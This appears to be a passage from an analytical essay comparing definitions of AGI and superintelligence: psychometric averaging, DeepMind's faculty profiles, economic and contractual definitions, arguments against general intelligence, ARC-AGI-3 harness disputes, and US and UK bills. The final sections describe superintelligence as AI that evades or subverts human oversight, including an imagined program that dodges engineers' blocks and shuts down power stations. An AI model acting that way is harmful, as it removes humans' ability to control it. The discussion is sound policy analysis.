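The s terms are the scores in the n domains. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, where the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores, takes its place. At p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/s for each score.

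Suppose a system scores 90 in eight domains and 10 in the other two. Its arithmetic mean is (8 × 90 + 2 × 10) / 10 = 74, its geometric mean is about 58, and its harmonic mean is 10 / (8/90 + 2/10), or about 35. A second system that scores 60 in every domain has a mean of 60 by all three methods. The first system therefore ranks higher by the arithmetic mean and lower by the other two.

Fourati's own measure averages the results over every p from −1 to 1 instead of using a single rule. The GPT scores in this comparison come from an earlier version of the Hendrycks data, in which GPT-5 had a total of 58.

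| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight domains at 90, two at 10 | 74 | 58 | 35 | 57 |
| All ten domains at 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

The figure of 16 depends heavily on how Fourati handles a zero. A geometric mean is zero if any score in it is zero, and GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so Fourati replaces that score with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times smaller would have halved the result to 8, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either number. Fourati also points out that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles. This is weak support, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another.

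The better argument for a stricter rule is that one missing ability can spoil the others, just as a broken fuel pump can stop an engine whose other parts work. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 30 out of 100, its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54. The larger increase seems to better reflect the practical difference between an assistant that forgets everything overnight and one that remembers some of it.

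But strict rules give the wrong result in other cases. A deaf person who scored zero for auditory processing and got full marks in the other nine domains would have a geometric mean of zero, yet nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence. The arithmetic mean would be 90, which seems fair to the deaf person but much too generous to a machine with amnesia. Any rule that treats all ten domains alike must give these two the same score. To tell them apart, we have to know how much other work depends on the missing ability, which an averaging formula doesn't measure.

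### A profile instead of a total

Google DeepMind's more recent proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), does not use a total score. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

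Researchers would first test a system on many tasks for each faculty. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty. The result would be a profile of ten percentages, such as 95% for reasoning and 20% for learning.

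The human sample is an important difference from the CHC method because it lets researchers measure how people actually perform. Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier efforts lacked robust comparisons with human performance, and the complaint has some merit. Hendrycks and colleagues describe what a well-educated adult should be able to do, but say that full marks represent a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain, a standard many graduates would not meet.

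Even without weights, a profile needs a rule for deciding what counts as AGI. Burnell and colleagues set a strict standard. They hold that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. A system above the human median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations.

It is also harder to meet than "as good as an average person" suggests, because most people would fail it. If the ten faculties varied independently, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be only about one in eleven.

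Burnell and colleagues published profiles only for imaginary systems, because many of the necessary tests did not exist. The announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Until researchers have good tests of all ten faculties and results from people who have taken them, the method can't show which systems have reached AGI.

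### Whether human tests work on machines

A test can be a good measure of an ability in people and a poor one in machines. A person who can repeat eight digits backwards probably has a good working memory, which will help with mental arithmetic and following directions. Psychologists know this because they have compared people's scores with how they do on other tasks. But a program could repeat a million digits backwards and be unable to do anything else.

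Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, illustrates the problem with an example from law. If a model answers a set of legal questions well, that could mean it is good at legal reasoning, or only that it is good at answering legal questions when someone supplies the relevant text. These conclusions lead to different expectations when a lawyer asks the model to find the current law itself, and more questions of the same sort won't show which is right.

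Results on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete visual patterns, are direct evidence that a human test can measure something different when a model takes it. Khoja and Hiscott report that the leading models did worse than most people when they saw the pictures. When given written descriptions of the same puzzles, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. People with normal sight can see the picture easily and have to work to find the pattern, but much of the difficulty for these models seems to have been in seeing the picture, so a low score would have been misleading about their reasoning.

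Morris and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that many psychological tests might not be valid for computers, and later methods take several precautions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions in case a developer has trained a model on the originals, and they usually treat success on a set of questions as necessary but not sufficient. Burnell and colleagues want private questions, outside auditors and several formats for each ability. Varying the format would probably have exposed the trouble with Raven's matrices.

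These precautions help researchers find out whether a machine really has an ability, but not whether the ability has the same consequences in a machine as in a person. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still need evidence connecting each faculty with real work, and say that anyone deploying a system should also test it on the actual job.

Researchers also disagree about how to treat tools. Many AI products look up facts on the internet, or keep notes and reread them later. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that a model that rereads a long transcript hasn't formed a memory, and that the method requires too much computation and becomes unreliable when a task needs weeks of context. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the human participants the same tools. But they acknowledge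 that a system that searches the internet for historical facts is no longer showing what it remembers.

The disagreement matters less if the tests are demanding enough. If a system with a notebook can use what it learned three weeks ago as well as a colleague would, it shouldn't be denied credit for lacking a human-like memory. If it can't, it will fail the test, and no one has to decide what a real memory is. This fits the principle of Morris and colleagues that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it.

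### Domains found by studying people

Researchers identified the CHC abilities by studying differences between people. Factor analysis can find an ability only if some people have more of it than others, because scores that don't vary can't correlate. An ability that every healthy adult had equally would not show up in the data, however important it was. A machine might lack such an ability and still pass every test on the list.

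DeepMind's list is less exposed to this problem because Burnell and colleagues also draw on brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. Studying a patient who has lost an ability can show how much everyone else relies on it, even if healthy people hardly differ in it.

Both lists still leave things out. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reproduces a version of the CHC theory with sixteen broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. Yet they give 10 points to auditory processing, and some of the points for speed depend on simple reaction times and mouse control. Their boundary is reasonable, but a different one could have changed the total. They also acknowledge that their example questions are specific to English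 and to some cultures.

Machines have abilities that are missing from a list of human faculties. Burnell and colleagues mention LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and direct image generation. They expect AI systems to develop more abilities that don't fit their ten faculties, and some human faculties may turn out not to matter for machines. They therefore treat the list as a starting point that researchers should revise as they learn more.

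That is a good answer if the aim is to define AGI. AGI usually means having the range of abilities that people have, so a list of human abilities is the right thing to check against. A machine that could only do extraordinary things no human can do would not be an AGI. For superintelligence, the human list is more of a hindrance. A CHC score stops at 100, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't try to extend it. They define superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words, without saying how to measure how far a system exceeds people.

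### OpenAI's definition by economic value

Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition still compares systems with people, but on work that employers and customers pay for rather than on psychological tests. It also requires autonomy, which Morris and colleagues keep separate, so a system that could do any job but needed a person to approve each step might not qualify.

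Morris and colleagues note two advantages of the definition. It does not depend on how the system works, and economic value offers a possible measure. Another advantage is that what people pay for different kinds of work shows how much they value each, which supplies weights that users of the psychological methods have to choose themselves. Morris and colleagues object, however, that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence and artistic creativity, may have no clear market price. They also worry that a system might have to be in use before anyone could measure its economic value.

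Evidence about actual work is also harder to get than test scores. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used sources from 2024 and 2025 to judge, under several kinds of definition, the claim that generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the CHC definition, and it could not be settled under the economic definition without evidence that machines could take over people's work. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the results illustrate how much depends on the choice of definition but do not measure it.

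A deeper problem is that economic value depends on prices, which a successful machine will change. Suppose people spend £100 on work, and a machine outperforms them at jobs worth £60 of it. Under the charter's definition, the machine is an AGI if it is autonomous enough. Its owner then rents it out so cheaply that the price of those jobs falls by three-quarters. If people buy the same amount of work as before, they now pay £15 for those jobs and £40 for the rest. The machine now outperforms people at only 27% of the work by value, so it no longer meets the definition, even though it works as well as before.

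OpenAI could solve this problem by using prices from a particular date, just as Genewein and colleagues limit their human experts to 2010 technology. It could also count hours of work or types of job instead of money. The charter does neither, which is tolerable in a mission statement but a serious weakness in a contract.

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft gave the term "AGI" contractual consequences. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement through the companies' public statements. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. This gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the announcement.

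A 2023 agreement, which the press reported in December 2024, replaced the vague phrase with a profit threshold. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Accountants can check that figure, but it no longer measures intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions without being intelligent. This objection defeats the profit test but not the charter's definition, since an iPhone doesn't outperform people at most work. Profit also depends on competitors. A company with the only system of its kind might make $100 billion, while two companies with equally good systems might drive each other's prices down and never make that much.

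In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. On 27 April they announced terms that no longer depended on it. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

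In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the age of AGI. The term had already lost its legal consequences. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), Brockman told the reporters that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of an idea about the company's mission. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither he nor Brockman specified a definition or a test.

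## The view that there is no general intelligence to exceed

Some researchers think it makes no sense to ask whether AGI has arrived, because no intelligence is general, including ours. In their view, evolution made people good at a limited set of tasks, and people mistake that set for all possible tasks because they can't see the others. If so, "general intelligence" describes neither people nor any machine anyone could build, and there is no general intelligence for a machine to exceed.

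### LeCun's claim and Hassabis's reply

The best-known holder of this view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. On a podcast in December 2025, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. His main example was chess, where a strong player has to search through many possible sequences of moves, which people don't have enough memory to do well. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he points out that a $30 gadget can beat you at chess, and that mathematicians could once make a career of filling in logarithm tables, which computers now do far better.

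Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would do well in every computable environment, which is what Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score measures. A general intelligence, in his sense, only has to be able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models roughly meet this standard. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but he found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, let alone the Boeing 747.

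The distinction is sound, but Hassabis's standard is very easy to meet. Given enough time and storage, an ordinary laptop could run any learning program, so by this standard it is as general as a person. LeCun and three co-authors replied two months later, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), that with the memory, time and attention people really have, they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis's remark about the 747 is harder to answer, because people designed the airliner within those limits and evolution hadn't prepared them to do it.

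### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues reject two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The second is that people can specialise in almost any field, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They argue that both reasons are circular because they define generality by what humans do. For example, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

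They say a useful definition must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and conclude that the popular definitions of AGI all fail. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system could do well in so many environments. They say the definition in OpenAI's charter can't be assessed because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps growing. They call the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because it uses a well-educated adult as the standard of generality, even though adults aren't general.

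This last charge is about the name. "As versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult" doesn't contradict itself, and there would be no inconsistency if Hendrycks and colleagues had called it "human-range AI". Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that the name of a whole field's goal matters, because researchers who believe that people are general may settle for imitating people.

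Their own proposal is superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. Focusing on learning is better than using a fixed list of skills, since nobody can test every skill separately. But SAI is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI. Read literally, the definition is also impossible to satisfy, because humans can already play some games perfectly, such as noughts and crosses.

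Speed of learning is also an incomplete measure. A system that learned to play chess badly in a minute would score higher than one that took a day to reach grandmaster level, unless the test set a required level of skill. Testers would still have to decide how much weight to give each task. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful, but suggest that economic value or social agreement might decide this.

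LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans "in all domains", and that he prefers the term "artificial super intelligence" because it assumes nothing about human intelligence. One participant in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, observed that most people would call such a machine an AGI. Another thought a reasonable version of his position would be purely a complaint about terminology. That seems right about definitions, although LeCun also disagrees with many of his colleagues about how to build such machines.

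### Kelly's case against a ladder of minds

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He challenges anyone to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at other things.

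Kelly also doubts that one machine could be best at everything, because engineers must always make trade-offs. Two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything the body does. He expects the same of artificial minds.

Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* answers the first argument with an example from baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw and hit, and there may be no single quantity that combines these skills. But every major-league centre fielder is far better at each of them than the blog post's author, and so is plainly the better player. Likewise, "smarter" can have a clear meaning when one mind is ahead in every dimension. A reader objected that we know what skills a centre fielder needs but have no comparable list for intelligence.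 That is a problem for comparing minds in every respect, but a definition can avoid it by listing the tasks that count.

The trade-off argument compares a general machine with specialised ones, whereas a superintelligence only has to outperform people. A general system could lose every game to a dedicated chess program and still beat every human player. Kelly also asks why humans couldn't already have reached maximum intelligence. LeCun's $30 gadget shows that they haven't, at least in chess.

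### What the no-free-lunch theorems establish

LeCun also argues that a completely general intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. According to the theorem for learning, if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average on cases they haven't seen.

Suppose someone tells you which of ten mushrooms are poisonous, and you have to classify three more. Those three could turn out in eight ways. Whatever you guess, you will get all three right in one case, two right in three cases, one right in three cases, and none right in one case. If all eight cases are equally likely, you will get half right on average, and so will someone who looks at the same evidence and always guesses the opposite. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) describes this pattern, in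 which every method makes each possible level of error in equally many situations.

The result depends on treating all eight outcomes as equally likely. Even if all ten known mushrooms were red and poisonous, the next red one would still have a one-half chance of being poisonous, because the pattern continues in as many of the possible worlds as it breaks. Learning is therefore impossible, and all methods predict equally badly.

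In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) denies that the theorems are a reason to believe that all problems are equally common in the real world. He compares two scientists who test several learning methods on held-back data. One then uses the method that did best, and the other uses the method that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, neither has an advantage. But it is hard to imagine a scientist choosing the worst method, so scientists must be assuming that some kinds of problem are more common than others.

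There is good evidence that they are right. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that almost every dataset is noise when all possible datasets are weighted equally. At most about one in 500 is regular enough to be compressed by ten bits, while real datasets are highly compressible. They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as pictures, and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks provably generalised well, even though the pictures had no spatial structure. The networks' preference for simple patterns helped on problems they weren't designed for. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, address the related problem of searching for the best solution. They explain that when problems are equally likely, all search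 methods perform the same on average only if the set of problems includes every reshuffling of each one. The sets that matter in practice probably don't include all these reshufflings.

Wolpert also cautions that knowing some problems are more common than others doesn't tell us which method suits them, so we have to find out by trying. But the theorems don't rule out a method that outperforms other methods, or people, across the problems that occur in the world.

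Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument about resources, which is different from Wolpert's. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but someone who has learned algebra doesn't start from nothing in physics. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can help, though they warn that unrelated ones can interfere with each other.

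They would rather have specialized AIs, such as one that predicts how proteins fold and another that does laundry. This may be good engineering advice, but it matters less for a definition. They accept that developers can combine specialized AIs into a larger system. Bostrom's definition doesn't depend on how a superintelligence works inside, so such a system could qualify if its parts worked together well enough.

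### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level intelligence" doesn't name a formal property. People differ in ability, education and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on which tasks to use, how to combine the results or what resources to allow. Even if researchers fixed a human standard, Majumdar says, people wouldn't count as general, because they fail at large sums that are trivial for a machine.

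Majumdar's alternative is a statement with several blanks to fill in:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

An agent is an AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing and time. The agent must meet nine conditions. One is breadth, which means performing adequately on all but a small, tolerated share of tasks drawn from that distribution. The others include adapting to new tasks, coping with small changes and using tools.

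The main theorem is that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof takes an agent that does well at one task and badly at another. The agent can pass if the distribution μ contains only the first task, but it fails if μ contains only the second. The proof is correct, but it assumes that a distribution can consist of a single task, and hardly anyone would call that a test of general intelligence.

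A second result is that an agent can stop meeting the definition when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks, and there is one task the agent can't do. If that task becomes 6% of the mix, the agent no longer qualifies. The theorem requires a change larger than the tolerated share of failures, although Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect. A change of 1% would be enough only if the agent was already failing at about 4% of tasks. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that can do every task in the family.

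Some of Majumdar's other conclusions are weaker than they look. The proof that universal robustness is impossible works only if the definition tolerates no failures. Another theorem limits the expected gap between an agent's average score on n practice tasks and its true average to √(2I/n), where I measures how much the trained agent depends on the particular tasks it practised. If I is 2 and n is 400, the expected gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A smaller I lowers this limit, so good practice results are better evidence of broad ability when I is small, not poor evidence as Majumdar concludes.

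Majumdar also argues that no program could examine the code of every possible agent and always decide correctly whether it is an AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which rules out any program that answers such questions about the behaviour of all programs. Rice's theorem depends on the fact that some programs run forever, but Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget. If there were finitely many tasks, a tester could run the agent on all of them, a possibility the proof doesn't address. Even if the proof succeeded, it would rule out only a method that works for every agent, and a tester might still reach a correct verdict about a particular one.

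The argument is right that a claim of generality is incomplete until someone specifies the tasks and how much each one counts. But many useful concepts are relative in this way. Whether a substance is poisonous depends on the species and the dose, yet toxicologists can still say definitely that cyanide is poisonous to people. Majumdar accepts that claims about AGI make sense once such details are specified, and the definition of ASI by Genewein and colleagues already specifies several of them.

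### Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale and builds this relativity into its definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a given scope of tasks. The definition takes into account what the learner already knew, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. If two people become equally good at a card game, one after ten hands and the other after a thousand, they have the same skill, but the first learned it more efficiently. The first person's achievement is less impressive if they already knew a very similar game.

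Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, explain why Chollet does not measure skill alone. Developers can get a high score by using huge amounts of data, and the score is then weak evidence of how the system would cope with something new. SAI is very close to Chollet's idea. Goldfeder and colleagues differ from him mainly in that they refuse to call such intelligence general and reject human performance as the benchmark.

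ARC-AGI, a series of tests that began with Chollet's 2019 paper, is meant to measure this kind of learning. The first two versions used fixed puzzles. The third, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of small interactive environments, each with several levels. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), the player gets no instructions and has to discover what the actions do, what it controls and what counts as winning.

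The score for each completed level compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline, which is close to the median of the people tested. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the rule:

level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

The score squares the ratio of the baseline number of actions to the player's, so a player that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. At launch, people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored below 1%. A model could score just under 1% even if it finished every level, by taking a little over ten times as many actions as the human baseline.

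By November the scores were very different, though they depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists two kinds of harness. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it has chosen to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Model | Date (2026) | Setup | Score |
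|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models at launch | March | ARC Prize's launch tests | Below 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Standard | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Standard | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives the November figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and for Claude in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

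OpenAI had declared the age of AGI based on the 99.9% score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. There had already been a similar dispute over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored only 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always tests the technical setup as well as the model, while ARC Prize wanted the same conditions for everyone. Standard conditions are better for comparing different companies' models, but an adapted setup that keeps the reasoning seems fairer for comparing a model with people, who don't forget their reasoning after each move.

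Even a perfect score covers only part of Chollet's definition. The scoring rule counts actions but doesn't account for how long a model thinks or what it learned in training. Running GPT-6 Astra on the test cost $19,000 with the Provider Adapter and $26,000 with the Standard harness. ARC Prize also designs its tests to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so they provide little evidence about performance on tasks outside the human range.

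The results still count against the claim that specialisation wins. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the top AI system in a July 2025 preview of the test was a neural network that learned by trial and error, with an efficiency of 12.58%. Sixteen months later, commercial general-purpose models were learning unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people.

### How much of the view survives

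LeCun is probably right that human intelligence is specialised, but this makes people easier to exceed. If people are good at only a small range of tasks, a machine has less to master before it outperforms them across that range. Outside that range, a simple program may be enough, as it was when computers replaced the people who made logarithm tables.

The view does rule out intelligence that is unlimited in scope. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can be better than another in some environments and at least as good in all the rest, so "exceeds people at everything" is impossible if "everything" includes every computable problem. If it means virtually everything people do or care about, none of these arguments rules it out. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" already has this narrower meaning.

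Because of this limit, a machine that outperformed people at every existing job might still fail at a kind of work that nobody had thought to test. Bostrom suggests that people with a superintelligence would never need to invent anything again. For that to be true, the machine would have to do well on problems that don't yet exist as well as on today's tasks, and no theorem guarantees that it would.

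Kelly's objection still applies to machines that are better than people at some things and worse at others, because whether they are smarter overall depends on how much each ability counts.

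## The view that superintelligence should be defined by loss of human control

Some legislators and campaigners define superintelligence by what a machine could do to human institutions. Kelly's objection doesn't apply to this definition because it doesn't compare abilities, so nobody has to decide how much skill at chess counts against skill at conversation. Under this definition, a machine that could defeat an army would qualify even if it were hopeless at poetry, and a machine that couldn't harm anyone would not, even if it outperformed every scientist.

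Supporters of such a power-based definition want the law to state the danger they fear, which is that people might be unable to stop a superintelligence. Intelligence matters to them only as a source of power. The Bishop of Hereford made a similar point in a House of Lords debate in January 2026 (Hansard, 2026). He said that if superintelligence only meant thinking much better than we can, and a machine did this in the service of the common good, "there would be little to fear". Many people in the field instead fear a machine that sets its own goals and acts independently. In the United States, Representative Greg Casar has called for a ban on "AI systems too powerful to control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

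There is a good legal reason to define superintelligence by the danger it poses. Laws on explosives, for example, regulate substances according to what they do when lit. A ban based on intelligence alone could also outlaw a machine that was better than people at everything but never threatened anyone.

Other speakers in the Lords kept to cognitive definitions. Lord Tarassenko thought the best definition was the top level of the DeepMind scheme by Morris and colleagues, which requires a system to outperform all humans and has no condition about control. Lord Strasburger described superintelligence as far superior to the best human brains. One of his fears was that a small group of people would control it and use it to make everyone else politically powerless. A definition that required superintelligence to be beyond all human control would exclude the system he feared.

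### What the bills require

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, in September 2025. Its definition of artificial superintelligence requires three features together:

1. The system can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
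2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It can potentially modify or improve itself "in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

A system can meet this definition without anyone having lost control of it. It qualifies even without the three features if someone could easily modify it to have them. It need only "potentially" be able to modify itself, with results that "could plausibly" get round human control. The definition ends by mentioning "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity", but it is unclear whether this is a further condition or a comment on why the others matter.

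S. 2938 would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy rather than ban superintelligence. Developers of very large models would be fined at least $1 million a day if they refused to take part. Loose wording does less harm in a research programme than in criminal law. The programme would also assess whether controlled systems could reach superintelligence, "exceed human oversight or operational control", or threaten humanity's existence. The drafters list these as separate outcomes, which suggests that they don't equate superintelligence with loss of control.

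Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar propose a ban in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The summary they released on 3 September 2026 counts a system as superintelligence if it passes either of two tests. A system passes the ability test if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It passes the disempowerment test if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

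The word "match" makes the ability test very broad. Genewein and colleagues would call a machine as capable as the median person an AGI and would set superintelligence far above that level, but the summary would ban both. OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the age of AGI in the same month. If he was right, the summary's ability test already covers a commercial product.

The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, and its full text is now public. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the ability test in that text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also describes a system that "exceeds" human ability, and reports that the other test covers the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment.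 A machine that only equalled people would meet the ability test in the summary but not the one that Stan and Cappelletti describe. The difference between equalling and exceeding human ability matters because violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The British bill leaves intelligence out of its definition of superintelligence. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, drafted the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an "ASI system" as an AI system that can do serious harm to British national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. An AI system is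 any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance, which would include a spam filter that learns from its users.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. Its definition, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, matches ControlAI's almost word for word. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, and *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support it, though ministers may consider narrower measures on national security.

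Two details of the British wording would matter in court. The bill doesn't specify whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one, and its five verbs differ greatly in strength. For example, a fraudster who stays ahead of the police has circumvented them without neutralising them. The requirement of serious damage to national security excludes petty cases, but a system that helped spies avoid detection might still qualify.

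Sobel has also proposed an amendment to a separate cyber security bill that would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment uses "superintelligence" only for AI that can evade human oversight, upset international stability and "autonomously compromise national security". The definition of an ASI system in Sobel's main bill does not include this requirement that the system act autonomously.

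### Three imagined systems

Three imaginary systems show how these texts differ. The *adviser* is far better than any person at every mental task, but it only answers questions and never acts on its own. The *adaptive program* spreads from computer to computer, changes its methods when engineers block it, and keeps shutting down power stations. The British authorities cannot stop it, though it can't hold a conversation or play noughts and crosses. The *obedient agent* is about as capable as an ordinary adult across most mental tasks. It can work alone for weeks, but it follows its operators' instructions and stops when they tell it to.

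| Definition | Adviser | Adaptive program | Obedient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Yes | No | No |
| S. 2938 | Only if someone could easily turn it into an agent | No | Yes, if it could modify itself in the relevant way |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | Yes | No | Yes |
| ControlAI's bill | Only if harm done by people following its advice counts | Yes | No |

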